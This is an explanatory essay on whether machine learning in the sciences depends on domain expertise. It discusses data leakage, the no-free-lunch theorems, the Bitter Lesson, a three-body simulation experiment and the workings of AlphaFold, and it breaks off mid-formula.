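# Machine Learning in the Sciences: Domain Knowledge, Failed Transfers and the Case of AlphaFold

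## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs derive rules from examples instead of having programmers write them. Since the early 2010s, researchers have applied methods that worked well on photographs, speech and text to biology, medicine, chemistry, physics and meteorology. Some of these projects changed their fields. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who worked on it, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with the protein designer David Baker. Many other projects reported good numbers but produced little that working scientists could use.

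The difference is often explained by domain knowledge, meaning what specialists in a science know about its objects, data, instruments and earlier results. The strong form of the claim is that machine learning applied to a science fails unless the people doing the work have deep domain knowledge. The weak form is that domain knowledge makes success more likely. One clear success by a team without such knowledge would refute the strong form, but a failure by a team of specialists would not, because domain knowledge could be necessary without being sufficient. The weak form is about frequencies, so a single case is little evidence for or against it. Testing it properly would require counting successes and failures among projects with and without specialists, including unpublished projects.

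Few writers state either form so bluntly. Rachel Thomas (2025), in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*, used a flawed study of enzymes to show how hard it is to evaluate AI results without deep domain expertise. Nina Miolane, in a 2025 essay that the Long Now Foundation republished, came near the weak form. She expected the best work from labs where specialists and AI researchers collaborate closely, or where one person masters both fields. Chris Anderson took the opposite view in *Wired* in 2008, when he announced the "end of theory" and argued that, with enough data, scientists could mine correlations without knowing anything about the subject beforehand. Hansen and Quinon (2023) disputed Anderson's view in *The importance of expert knowledge in big data and machine learning*. They examined a skin cancer classifier and AlphaFold, and found expert knowledge at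 nearly every step of both.

Their skin cancer case also shows an ambiguity in the strong form. In 2017 Esteva and colleagues trained a neural network on 129,450 images to classify skin lesions about as accurately as dermatologists. According to Hansen and Quinon, the researchers did not need specialist knowledge of cell division or the causes of skin cancer. But dermatologists had labelled the images, and the team used earlier dermatology to group 2,032 lesion types, some very rare, into 757 classes with enough images in each.

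Deep domain knowledge was certainly present in the data. *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026) reports that researchers in human-computer interaction tie the term to the expert who holds the knowledge, and in that sense its presence depends on who worked on the model. If knowledge stored in a dataset counts, the strong claim is close to trivially true, because specialists made nearly every scientific dataset. The version worth testing requires the people building the model to have the knowledge themselves, which is a bold claim and may well be false.

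### What moves from one field to another

"Transfer" can mean several things that people tend to confuse. One is the transfer of an architecture, meaning the number and kinds of layers in a neural network and how they connect. The first AlphaFold, of 2018, was partly a transfer of this sort. *Folding Into Greatness* (Mihai, 2025) reports a lecture in which Jumper described feeding evolutionary data about proteins into "the standard computer vision network" and training it hard.

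A research community's working methods can also move between fields, such as holding back some data for scoring, agreeing on a shared test and having groups compete on it. Thomas (2026), in *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences*, pointed out that both AlphaFold and AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012, came out of long-running competitions. People move between fields too. Thomas took a master's degree in microbiology and immunology after nearly twenty years in mathematics, machine learning and AI ethics, and Jumper came to proteins from theoretical physics.

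Any of these can transfer without the others. For example, a biology lab can download an architecture without adopting the testing habits that made it trustworthy elsewhere. A machine-learning team can also apply those habits to data for which they give the wrong answer.

### Where domain knowledge enters a project

Hansen and Quinon sort the expert knowledge in such projects by context: defining the problem, creating the dataset, preparing it, testing the model, and in some cases choosing the architecture. They set aside what happens once the model is in use. Regrouped a little, and with use of the results added back, their scheme gives five points of entry:

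- Choosing the question. Deep-learning practitioners often automate a task without understanding what specialists most need, according to *Gaps and Risks of AI in the Life Sciences* (2024), and people then have to fill the gaps by tedious or impractical means.
- Understanding how the data were made. Hansen and Quinon contrast two blanks in a table. An average of the surrounding days will often do for a missing temperature, but a missing sales figure may mean that the shop was closed, and then the right value is zero.
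- Designing the model. The *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) covers a benchmark in which people worked with AI agents on data-science problems. Several participants with healthcare data knew the medically normal ranges for vital signs and built features, the quantities a model takes as input, from how each patient compared with them.
- Choosing baselines and tests. In a first screening for skin cancer, a false alarm costs a further examination and a missed cancer may cost far more, so a plain count of errors is a poor measure of the model.
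- Judging the output. The enzyme model that Thomas wrote about assigned one gene of the bacterium *E. coli* the job of making mycothiol, a compound that *E. coli* does not make. Someone who does not know that fact sees nothing odd in the prediction.

### Training, testing and scores that mislead

To train a model, researchers show it examples with known answers, called the training set, and adjust its internal numbers, the parameters, until its outputs match those answers. A large network can match the training set almost perfectly by fitting its errors and chance patterns, so its score there is little evidence of how well it generalizes, meaning how well it does on new cases. Researchers therefore score the finished model on a test set of examples they held back from training.

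Many rules will fit the same training examples, so a model needs some reason to settle on one. An inductive bias is an assumption, built in beforehand, that makes the model prefer some solutions. Esteva's team rotated their lesion photographs and flipped them upside down to enlarge the training set, which also taught the network that orientation carries no information. That is true for skin lesions, but Hansen and Quinon note that upside-down copies make no sense for recognizing faces. AlphaFold's designers built in assumptions about geometry, including that the distances between three points must be able to form a triangle. A correct assumption lets a model learn from fewer examples, and knowing which assumptions are correct often requires domain knowledge.

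A test score is meaningful only when compared with a baseline, the simpler or established method that the new model has to beat. If 95 of every 100 patients are healthy, a program that always answers "healthy" is right 95% of the time but has learned nothing about the disease. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) reports that complex deep-learning models (networks of many layers) brought only modest gains over simpler models on data from quantum gases, which are clouds of atoms cooled close to absolute zero. The deep-learning models were also harder to interpret. Without the simpler models for comparison, the same scores might have looked like a large gain from deep learning.

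Data leakage, in which a model is trained on information it would not have in real use, is the most common reason a score comes out too high. In the enzyme study, 135 of about 450 supposedly new predictions were already in the online database from which the researchers had built their training set. Leakage can also be less obvious. Proteins come in families with similar sequences and shapes, so if researchers split a protein collection at random, close relatives end up in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well because it was trained on similar proteins. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, guarded against this by testing on structures released after the cut-off date for the training data. For one of their main tests, they also left out proteins that closely resembled anything in the training set, a precaution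 that requires knowing about protein families.

Even with a clean split, a test score can overstate how well a model performs. If an instrument or a questionnaire distorts every record in the same way, the test set contains the same distortion, and a model that has learned it scores higher as a result. Thomas makes the related point that more data of the same kind does not help when the bias is systematic.

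### The protein structure problem

A protein begins as a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. Physical forces fold the chain into an intricate shape, which largely determines what the protein can do, such as carrying oxygen or copying DNA. Protein structure prediction means working out this shape from the order of the amino acids.

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen estimates in *How is AI impacting science?* (2023) that reading the order of a protein's amino acids from the genome costs no more than cents. Determining the protein's shape takes a year or more of a doctoral student's time and perhaps $100,000, Jumper said on Science Friday's *How Alphafold Has Changed Biology Research, 5 Years On* (2025). Researchers must produce enough of the protein, purify it, find the right conditions for a sample and collect good data, and any of these steps can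 fail, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. For X-ray crystallography, the most common technique, they must also get the molecules to form a regular crystal, which can take a year. Scientists find new sequences about 3,000 times faster than new structures, Jumper said in his Nobel lecture, quoted in the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Dr. John M. Jumper* (2025).

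The results go into the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. It started in the 1970s and now holds more than 200,000 structures. About 82.5% come from crystallography, according to Wych's *AlphaFold Has a Data Problem*. Crystallographers almost always cool the crystal to around minus 175 degrees Celsius, record how it scatters X-rays, and then adjust a model of the molecule to fit the recorded scattering. The archived structure is this fitted model, and the scattering it implies still differs from the recorded scattering by about 25% on average. Wych therefore doubts that a program trained on the archive captures how proteins move at body temperature. This doubt matters for how AlphaFold's predictions can be used, and raising it takes a structural biologist or someone who has talked to one.

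Before the 1990s the field had no fair way to tell whether a prediction method worked. Developers tested their methods on structures they already knew, or refined them until they succeeded on particular proteins, which Jumper has called a form of self-deception. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run a blind test every two years since 1994. Experimental groups give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose structures they have just solved or will soon solve, but have not made public. Competing groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental results. Assessors may not compete in the parts they judge. In the 2024 round, according to CASP (2026), more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models for more than 150 targets. The hardest targets, in a category that organisers called free modelling, had no detectable relatives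 among known structures.

Assessors score a prediction in several ways, of which GDT and lDDT matter most here. For GDT, the global distance test, they lay the predicted structure over the measured one and ask how many of the protein's amino acids end up close to where they should be. Distances are in ångströms (Å), ten-billionths of a metre; a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å across. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula:

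GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1, P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their measured positions. If 60% fall within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and 98% within 8 Å, the GDT is their average, 82.

The local distance difference test (lDDT) scores a prediction without laying it over the measured structure. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* describes the calculation, which takes every pair of atoms within 15 Å of each other in the measured structure and checks whether the prediction keeps their distance to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The score is the average share of distances kept across the four tolerances, from 0 to 100. If a program predicts both rigid halves of a hinged protein correctly but gets the angle of the hinge wrong, GDT drops sharply, because only one half can be laid over its counterpart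 at a time, while lDDT barely changes.

*An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that the first AlphaFold led the free-modelling category at CASP in 2018, with a summed z-score (a tally of how far a group stands above the average entrant) of 52.8 against 36.6 for the runner-up. In 2020 a completely redesigned AlphaFold 2 predicted protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best method, and matched experimental accuracy in most cases.

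Other groups have since built on AlphaFold 2, and predictions for complexes of several proteins became much more accurate in 2022. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* described the folding of single protein domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins, as nearly solved by 2024. That year CASP's organisers saw signs of a plateau in other areas, and they focused the 2026 round on problems where deep learning had not yet succeeded.

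### What would count as failure

A transferred method fails if it brings no gain over a simple baseline, if it does not generalize to new cases, or if the field has no use for what it produces. The first two can occur together. CASP's organisers reported in 2026 that deep-learning methods for predicting RNA and DNA structures had usually done no better than classical ones, and that both kinds failed badly where no similar structure was known. Newer methods were arriving quickly, and the 2026 round included new targets to test them.

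Usefulness is harder to define because it depends on what specialists already have and how much they must trust a result before acting on it. The 2018 AlphaFold beat every competitor on proteins that were new to all the programs, so it met the standards for both baseline and generalization. But Jumper himself said of it, "We were far below what experimentalists needed to trust it."

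## Four explanations of success and failure

Two years after the version that Jumper described, AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough for experimentalists to use. Many other machine-learning projects in the sciences never got that far, and people explain the difference in four main ways. Some credit the domain knowledge of those who do the work. Some credit scientists who learned machine learning themselves. Some think that general methods work best once there is enough data, and others think that protein structure was a problem well suited to machine learning. The explanations overlap, and some people hold two of them or have changed their minds. But they lead to different advice for the next project: hire specialists, retrain specialists, buy computers, or look for a better problem.

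### Domain understanding decides

The case for domain knowledge starts with the data. Thomas argues that people treat data as objective truth even though it results from many decisions about what to include and what to ask. Her example is a British COVID-19 app that had no preset entries for many symptoms of long COVID. She wants domain experts involved at every stage, from collecting the data to building the model.

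Miolane, in the essay that Long Now republished, adds that scientific data are often scarce and noisy. MedPix, a leading medical image database, holds about 59,000 images, and one of the largest public collections of high-resolution 3D images of human stem cells holds about 32,000. She estimates that this is about a thousandth of what AI needs. In cryo-electron microscopy, which photographs frozen molecules with a beam of electrons, the important details are 100 times weaker than the noise. In response, scientists have redesigned the building blocks of neural networks to work with little data, and have cleaned, annotated and merged 529 microscopy datasets into a single training set.

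Measurements also differ from the text that language models learn from in that they come with no explanation. People write sentences after they have made some sense of the world, so a model trained on text gets part of that understanding along with the words.

Hansen and Quinon call expert knowledge "essential and inherent" to these methods. They think it highly unlikely that anyone will ever manage without it, though they hesitate to rule it out. One of their reasons is that doctors will find kinds of skin cancer that no dataset yet contains, and people will have to add them and retrain the model. Andrews (2025) argues more generally in *The Immortal Science of ML* that any inference from observed to unobserved cases needs prior assumptions, so "theory-free" machine learning does not exist. Researchers who try to do without theory still make assumptions, but they stop examining them. They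 then mistake statistical artefacts for real structure, or their own arbitrary modelling choices for discoveries.

Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. No program can get from examples to new cases without assumptions.
2. The fewer and noisier the examples, the more depends on the assumptions being right.
3. In most sciences the examples are few and noisy.
4. Specialists are the people who know which assumptions hold in their science.
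5. Therefore whether a project succeeds depends mainly on whether specialists shape it.

If this is right, teams without specialists should fail more often, and for reasons a specialist could have named in advance. AlphaFold should also lose much of its accuracy without the parts that encode biology and geometry. Specialists should have less of an advantage where data are plentiful, as Miolane accepts. She thinks AI could perhaps plan chemical syntheses and design materials on its own, because simulations in those fields are mature and experiments give usable feedback.

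### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, give mathematical support to the premise about assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on earlier mornings. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 possible rules for guessing.

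The rule "always guess T" makes no mistakes if the history is TTT and three if it is NNN. It makes one mistake in three of the other histories and two in the remaining three. Its average error rate is

(1 × 0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1) / 8 = 1/2

A rule that looks more like learning is to guess T on the first morning and then repeat whatever happened the day before. It makes no mistakes in TTT, one in TTN, TNN and NNN, two in TNT, NTT and NNT, and three in NTN, so its average accuracy is also 1/2. The same is true of all 128 rules.

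The general theorem covers learning from labelled examples. If every possible way of labelling the unseen cases is equally likely, the seen cases carry no information about the unseen ones, and every learning algorithm is wrong on yes-or-no questions half the time on average.

Researchers often choose between methods by cross-validation, which means holding back parts of the training data in turn and keeping the method that does best on them. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that, over all possible problems, a scientist who kept the worst-scoring method would do better than one who kept the best-scoring method as often as worse. Almost nobody would work that way, so scientists must be assuming something about which problems the world contains, though nobody has managed to write the assumption down.

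Wolpert does not think that all problems are equally likely, and he warns against reading the theorems that way. His more useful result is a formula for how well an algorithm does. In simplified form it is

average performance = Σ P(f) × (performance on f)

where f runs over all possible problems, P(f) is the probability that the world poses problem f, and Σ means adding up over all of them. An algorithm does well if it is strong on the problems that actually come up. For Wolpert, showing that some problems are likelier than others is not enough to justify a particular algorithm, because the algorithm also has to match the likely ones.

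Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every learner needs a bias but deny that this leaves all learners equally unjustified. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules that the user picks for the problem at hand. Such a method can be the best available relative to that set. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states that no set of candidates has a justification that holds everywhere, so someone or something has to choose one for each problem.

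### Do the assumptions have to come from experts?

The no-free-lunch theorems do not settle who or what should make the choice. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that a general bias towards simple, structured answers is enough to make some algorithms better than others, although people often cite the theorems to show that algorithms must be designed for a particular domain. The paper's ideal algorithms are computable only in the limit, so the proof does not provide a practical method.

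Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) applied the argument to real data in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so a low value means the data have a pattern. Random data almost never have one. The chance that a program at least k bits shorter than a random string can produce it is at most 2^(1−k), which for 20 bits is about one in 500,000. Real datasets, by contrast, can be compressed heavily. The no-free-lunch theorems average over all conceivable datasets, nearly all of them patternless, so they have little bearing on the data that scientists encounter.

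The team also tested whether convolutional networks, which engineers had designed for photographs, could work in unrelated fields. They took tables of data with no spatial structure, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, and rearranged the numbers into images for the networks. They could still prove limits on the networks' errors on new cases, and these limits accounted for most of the networks' performance. They also found that choosing among many models by cross-validation reduces accuracy only slightly, so a person without specialist knowledge might find a workable assumption by trial.

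Wolpert had already objected that an earlier argument of this type simply assumes a particular P(f). He is right, but his objection does not support the claim about experts, because no biologist is needed to supply the assumption that the world is mostly simple. Premise 4 therefore does not follow from the theorems and needs separate evidence.

What survives is a point about quantity. Goldblum and colleagues use a standard bound on how much worse a learned rule can do on new cases than on its training cases. With probability 1 − δ,

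error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

Here h is the learned rule, n is the number of training examples, and P(h) is the probability that the learner gave the rule before seeing any data. Suppose δ is 0.05 and P(h) is 2^(−10,000). With a million examples the last term is about 0.06, so the error on new cases is at most six percentage points higher than on the training examples. With 10,000 examples the term is 0.59 and the guarantee is nearly useless. An assumption that raised P(h) to 2^(−100) would bring the term back to 0.06 with the same 10,000 examples. In this formula, a good assumption can therefore lower the term as much as a hundred times more data would. This is the strongest argument for domain knowledge in fields where each example is expensive.

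Specialists can also supply bad assumptions. The astronomer Johannes Kepler knew of only six planets when he found that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. He looked for a link because he believed that something from the Sun pushed the planets along. A century and a half later the German astronomers Johann Titius and Johann Bode fitted a different rule, in which a planet's distance depends on its place in the order from the Sun, partly because they thought the Creator would not have left a gap. Their rule correctly placed Uranus and the dwarf planet Ceres but failed badly for Neptune.

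### Scientists who learn machine learning

Jeremy Howard and Rachel Thomas co-founded fast.ai, which teaches deep learning to people from other fields. Howard is the clearest advocate of the view that breakthroughs come from domain experts who learn deep learning themselves. In Future's *The rise of domain experts in deep learning*, he said that the most interesting results he had seen came from such experts.

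Howard argues that machine learning has become quick to learn, while knowledge of a scientific field takes much longer to acquire and is needed to see which of the field's problems matter. His students almost never train a model from scratch but adapt one that somebody else has trained. He thinks that a person who knows the older kinds of network can understand the transformer, the general architecture behind today's language models, in a few hours. He mentions students from proteomics, library science and chemoinformatics, and one who worked on malaria diagnosis, which he says is not the top problem for people in San Francisco. If he is right, the scarce skill is knowing what to build, and scientists who retrain should produce more useful work than machine-learning experts who look for a scientific field to work on.

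Howard's evidence is his own impression of the students in the course he teaches, and students who gave up are less likely to have told him about it. In the blog post *Domain-expertise matters*, written after the 2024 Nobel Prize, Angeles makes the opposite bet, that it matters more for engineers to learn biology than for biologists to learn machine learning. Angeles also thinks it a costly mistake to staff a biology company with ten machine-learning engineers and one junior scientist, and would spend more of the payroll on scientists. Neither Howard nor Angeles gives a count of projects.

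In *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, Channing and Ghosh (2025) propose training people in both fields and creating special posts for them, rather than converting either side. They argue that this is needed because the two groups disagree about what success means. Machine-learning researchers look for accurate predictions, while scientists look for mechanisms and experimental confirmation. For example, a model might predict rainfall very well by fitting the seasonal cycle in its training data, then fail when the climate shifts. Someone who knows climate physics would distrust the model before it failed.

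People tend to confuse two versions of this explanation, that a single person needs both skills and that the team needs both, however it divides them. Miolane treats the two as equally good. The team version is hard to tell apart from the claim that specialists should shape the project. The single-person version goes further, because it implies that something is lost when knowledge has to pass between colleagues. For instance, an idea for a network's design may come only to someone who understands both the molecule and the mathematics. Researchers could test this version by comparing mixed teams of specialists with teams of the same size and budget that include someone trained in both. Studying scientists who retrained would not settle the question, since they might have done as well with a good collaborator.

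### General methods win once there is enough data

The computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, claimed that in AI research "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". Looking back over 70 years of the field, he observed that researchers have often tried to build their knowledge into their programs, and that this always helps in the short term but eventually reaches a plateau and even holds progress back. The breakthrough, he argued, then comes from methods that use more computation for search and learning.

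His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of most researchers, who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers replaced their hand-made descriptions of edges and shapes with neural networks.

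Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially. Within one research project the available computation looks fixed, so adding domain knowledge seems the only way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available. By then the built-in knowledge has often made the program too complicated to use the extra computation well, and the time spent adding that knowledge is lost.

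Howard had taken a similar line earlier and more bluntly. Aldhous (2012) interviewed him for *Specialist Knowledge Is Useless and Unhelpful* when he was president of Kaggle, a company that runs prize competitions in prediction. Kaggle had nearly 64,000 registered users, and its contests ranged from marking school essays to predicting the biological properties of possible drugs. Howard said that experts arrived sure of the answers and that other entrants easily beat them within a couple of weeks. He told specialists that their decades of knowledge were "not only useless, they're actually unhelpful". The random forest, a method that builds many simple decision trees on small random samples of the data and averages their answers, won repeatedly. Howard liked it because entrants could include any number of odd ideas and let the algorithm find which ones worked.

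The contests are good evidence about the model-fitting stage of the work. By the time a Kaggle competition opens, the sponsor has chosen the question, collected the data and decided how to score entries. Howard himself said that experts are needed early on, to work out what problem to solve. His two interviews therefore conflict less than they seem to, since one is mainly about fitting models to a given dataset and the other about finding something worth modelling. But in 2012 he also called it actively unhelpful for experts to discuss whether an idea makes sense, which is hard to reconcile with Thomas's examples.

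Sutton does not discuss the natural sciences, and his argument applies to them only if enough measurements already exist or computation can create a substitute. In Go, a program can play against itself, so computation produces as much data as anyone wants, and speech recordings and photographs are cheap to collect. Measuring a protein structure is slow and expensive, and faster chips do not speed up crystal growth. The substitute could be a simulation or distilled data, meaning training examples whose answers come from another model instead of from measurement.

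With that premise added, success should depend on the amount of data and computation, whoever does the work. Outsiders should do well wherever the dataset is large, and later versions of a successful system should need fewer hand-made parts. Sutton's argument is open to a mild objection even in computer vision, one of his own examples. He notes that modern vision networks still have convolution and certain invariances built in, and these are assumptions about images, though very general ones.

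### An experiment with three bodies

A small 2026 experiment compared built-in knowledge with scale under nearly ideal conditions. The task was to predict how three bodies move under each other's gravity. A simulation can supply unlimited data, and the law behind the data fits in a program of only about a thousand bits. The motion can be chaotic, so a network gains little by memorizing old paths.

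The experimenter trained five networks, each with about 37,000 parameters, on 20 million samples from 100,000 simulated ten-second trajectories. One was a transformer with almost no physics built in. Another was a graph neural network, which passes messages between every pair of bodies, so the idea that bodies act on each other in pairs is built into its design. A third was penalized for failing to conserve energy, and a fourth computed the total energy and derived the motion from it. The fifth was a plain network.

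The graph network beat all the others, including the two with energy built in, on both short predictions and whole trajectories. The choice of assumption therefore mattered as much as having one. The small transformer produced single bodies wiggling through empty space, as though it had memorized what an orbit looks like but not the relation between bodies that produces it.

Doubling the size of every network barely changed the error on short predictions. The experimenter then built a transformer with about a million parameters, about 13 times as many as the enlarged graph network had, and trained it on three times the data. The graph network was still more accurate on predictions of ten time steps, but the large transformer made smaller errors in both position and energy on 30-second trajectories. The graph network was better for roughly the first ten seconds, the length of the training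 trajectories, and the transformer was better after that.

Both models still broke the laws of physics. In one test the transformer made a body veer away from the others at about 18 seconds for no reason. In another the experimenter set up a Sun, Earth and Moon that moved in one plane, with no force pushing them out of it. The transformer moved the Earth and Moon out of the plane at once. The graph network roughly kept to the plane but sent the Earth speeding towards the Sun. Channing and Ghosh show a similar result from other researchers, in which a transformer predicted planets' paths very accurately but the forces it had learned looked nothing like Newton's.

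Sutton's supporters can fairly cite the long trajectories as evidence, because the general network overtook the specialized one there with only more parameters and more samples. But those samples were easy to generate, while the Protein Data Bank cannot be expanded so quickly. The comparison was also uneven. The transformer received its last eight positions as input and the graph network did not, which may account for part of the lead.

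The result is also a problem for Goldblum and colleagues. A thousand-bit rule would have explained every sample, but the large transformer did not find it, even with 60 million samples. A general bias towards simplicity evidently does not guarantee that a network finds the simple law. The ranking of the models also depended on the test, and an experimenter who had looked only at ten-step errors would have picked the graph network. Choosing a better test and noticing that planets should not leave their plane both take some physics, although an introductory course would be enough.

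### The problem decides

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024), who leads Google DeepMind, lists three features that make a problem suitable for AI. The problem should have a massive combinatorial search space, meaning far too many possible answers to try one by one. It should have a clear objective, a number that the program can raise or lower. It should also have a lot of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.

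Protein structure fits the list. A typical protein could take an estimated 10³⁰⁰ shapes, compared with 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions in Go. In the conversation *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis described the roughly 150,000 known structures as "just about enough data". He gave minimizing free energy as an example of an objective in a natural system, since a protein tends to settle into the shape with the least free energy. He also said that his company looks for "root node" problems, whose solution opens up new branches of research, but this is a test of whether a problem is worth solving, not whether AI can solve it.

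Others have argued that Hassabis's list should also include a blind test. Thomas says that the PDB and CASP made AlphaFold possible. She adds that a test free of data leakage is hard to construct, and that CASP needed a dedicated committee with real funding to do it well. Channing and Ghosh go further and call CASP's clear formulation of the problem and its consistent scoring the critical contribution. They contrast this with a typical cancer genomics study, which might measure 10,000 genes in only 100 patients.

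Angeles makes the same case by arguing that the problem was well posed. The task was clearly defined as finding the most likely structure for a given sequence. The field agreed on how to measure error and on which cases to cover, since it could set aside intrinsically disordered proteins, which have no fixed shape. Angeles contrasts this with companies that promise to "solve genomics" and says that no algorithm can solve a problem that nobody has properly stated.

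All these versions rest on the same reasoning. Training a model means improving a score on examples. It works if the score captures what scientists want and the examples cover the cases they care about, and a blind test shows whether both are true. Proteins met these conditions, but most scientific questions do not. On this view, AlphaFold's success is better evidence about proteins than about the people who built it. Other fields with a large archive and an agreed test should have similar successes, and fields without them should not, however good their researchers are.

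This view has difficulty explaining the timing. The archive, the contest and the scores were in place long before 2020 and were open to every group that entered CASP. Hassabis said in his lecture that the field made little progress for about a decade before the first AlphaFold. Having a well-posed problem may explain why proteins came before, say, cancer, but it cannot explain why one team succeeded when its rivals had the same data and test. Hassabis does not claim that it does. He calls AlphaFold 2 a hybrid system, with evolutionary and physical constraints built into its architecture.

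It is also easy to call a problem well-posed after somebody has solved it. Hassabis says a lot of problems fit his description, so the criteria would be more informative if people applied them in advance and recorded the predictions that failed.

Angeles adds that biophysicists, crystallographers and biochemists had made the problem well-posed long before the computer scientists arrived. If so, AlphaFold depended on deep domain knowledge, much of it from people who never worked on AlphaFold.

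### Where the explanations disagree

Since each explanation allows for some of what the others stress, general arguments will not settle much. Six questions separate them better.

- What carried AlphaFold's accuracy? Researchers can test this by ablation, which means removing one part of a model and measuring how much performance drops. A large loss from removing the parts that encode biology would favour domain knowledge. If a plainer network with more data and computation did as well, that would favour Sutton.
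- Who supplied those parts? They may have come from structural biologists on the team, from people trained in both fields, or from machine-learning researchers who had read the literature. The last possibility would damage the claim that the builders need deep knowledge, but it would leave open how much reading counts as deep.
- Why do projects fail? The cause could be ignorance of the science, ordinary carelessness with test data, too few examples, or a question that nobody had made precise. These are hard to tell apart. A team that lets related proteins into both its training and test sets has made a machine-learning error because it did not know a fact of biology.
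- Does the recipe repeat? If the problem decides, similar methods should work wherever there is a comparable archive and test, and should stall elsewhere. If the people decide, the results should depend more on who makes the attempt.
- Do outsiders succeed? Any apparent case needs checking for help from specialists, who may have labelled the data, built the simulator or chosen the score.
- Does the knowledge have to sit in people? It might also reach a project through an archive, a published baseline or a general-purpose AI model that has been trained on the scientific literature. In that case domain knowledge could be indispensable even though nobody on the team had it.

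## How AlphaFold 2 works and which parts carried its accuracy

In *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, a talk to startup founders, Jumper said that AlphaFold 2 scored about 30 GDT points higher than the first AlphaFold. The gain could have come from knowledge of proteins, machine learning research or data. A list of the system's features does not separate these sources, because a component that looks like biology may rely only on school geometry. It helps to know what fact each part relies on and what happened when researchers removed parts or data.

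### The first AlphaFold

The 2018 system started from a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), a table of evolutionarily related protein sequences with one protein per row and matching positions in the same column. Jumper and colleagues describe programs of that generation as converting one "image" into another. For a protein of 300 amino acids, each image is a 300 by 300 grid with a square for every pair of positions. The first image shows how strongly the two positions vary together in evolution, and the second shows how far apart they are in the folded protein.

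A convolutional network, borrowed from computer vision, did the conversion and also predicted the angles along the protein's backbone. *Before and after AlphaFold2* describes a separate step that combined the predictions into a potential, a score that falls as a structure better matches them. The program then adjusted the chain little by little to lower the score.

Knowledge of proteins therefore entered through the evolutionary data and the final folding step. The network between them was built on an assumption carried over from work on photographs, that the squares next to a given square hold most of the information about it. This is only partly true for proteins. The distance between positions 20 and 250 also depends on how far each of them is from position 140, and the squares for those two distances are far from the square for 20 and 250 in the grid.

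Newer borrowed networks did not solve the problem either. Jumper told the founders that replacing the convolutional network with a transformer gives about the same accuracy, and that the real change came only after much experimenting and many more ideas. *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, the slides of his Nobel lecture, outlines how the team got there. The team temporarily set evolutionary data aside to work out how to build physics into a network, which also forced it to throw away its highly tuned programs. Around October 2018, it fed the first AlphaFold's predicted distances into a new module that produced a structure directly. This was about 2 GDT worse than the published system, but it suggested that a single network could do the whole job.

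The team then started over on evolutionary data. Its new networks learned to fill in missing parts of an MSA, alternating between operations along each sequence and operations across the sequences. Jumper wrote that this was "almost immediately better" than the earlier work, because the operations now matched the scientific problem.

### From related sequences to a table of pairs

The main biological fact behind AlphaFold 2 is that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together in evolution, even if they are far apart in the chain, as *Starting at Go* explains. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 20 attracts a negatively charged one at position 85. A mutation that reverses one charge makes them repel each other, and the protein may keep its shape only if a second mutation reverses the other charge. Across many species, the two columns of the MSA then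 vary together, so a researcher can guess from the MSA alone that the positions touch. Researchers were already building prediction methods on this idea by around 2010, so AlphaFold's competitors could use it too.

Earlier programs worked from correlation statistics that their designers had chosen, whereas AlphaFold 2 takes in the MSA itself. During training, Jumper and colleagues hid or altered some of the letters in the MSA and had the network restore them, much as some language models learn by filling in missing words. The network learned to use the correlations without a predefined formula. The design still relied on the biological fact behind the correlations but dropped some of the specialist methods built around it.

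Alongside the MSA, the network keeps a second table, the pair representation, with an entry for every pair of positions. Each entry is a list of numbers that describes how the two amino acids relate to each other. The table relies on the fact that the distances between an object's parts determine its shape, except that an object and its mirror image have the same distances.

The MSA updates the pair table through a sum over all the sequences. In simplified form,

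change to pair (i, j) = Σ_s a(s, i) × b(s, j)

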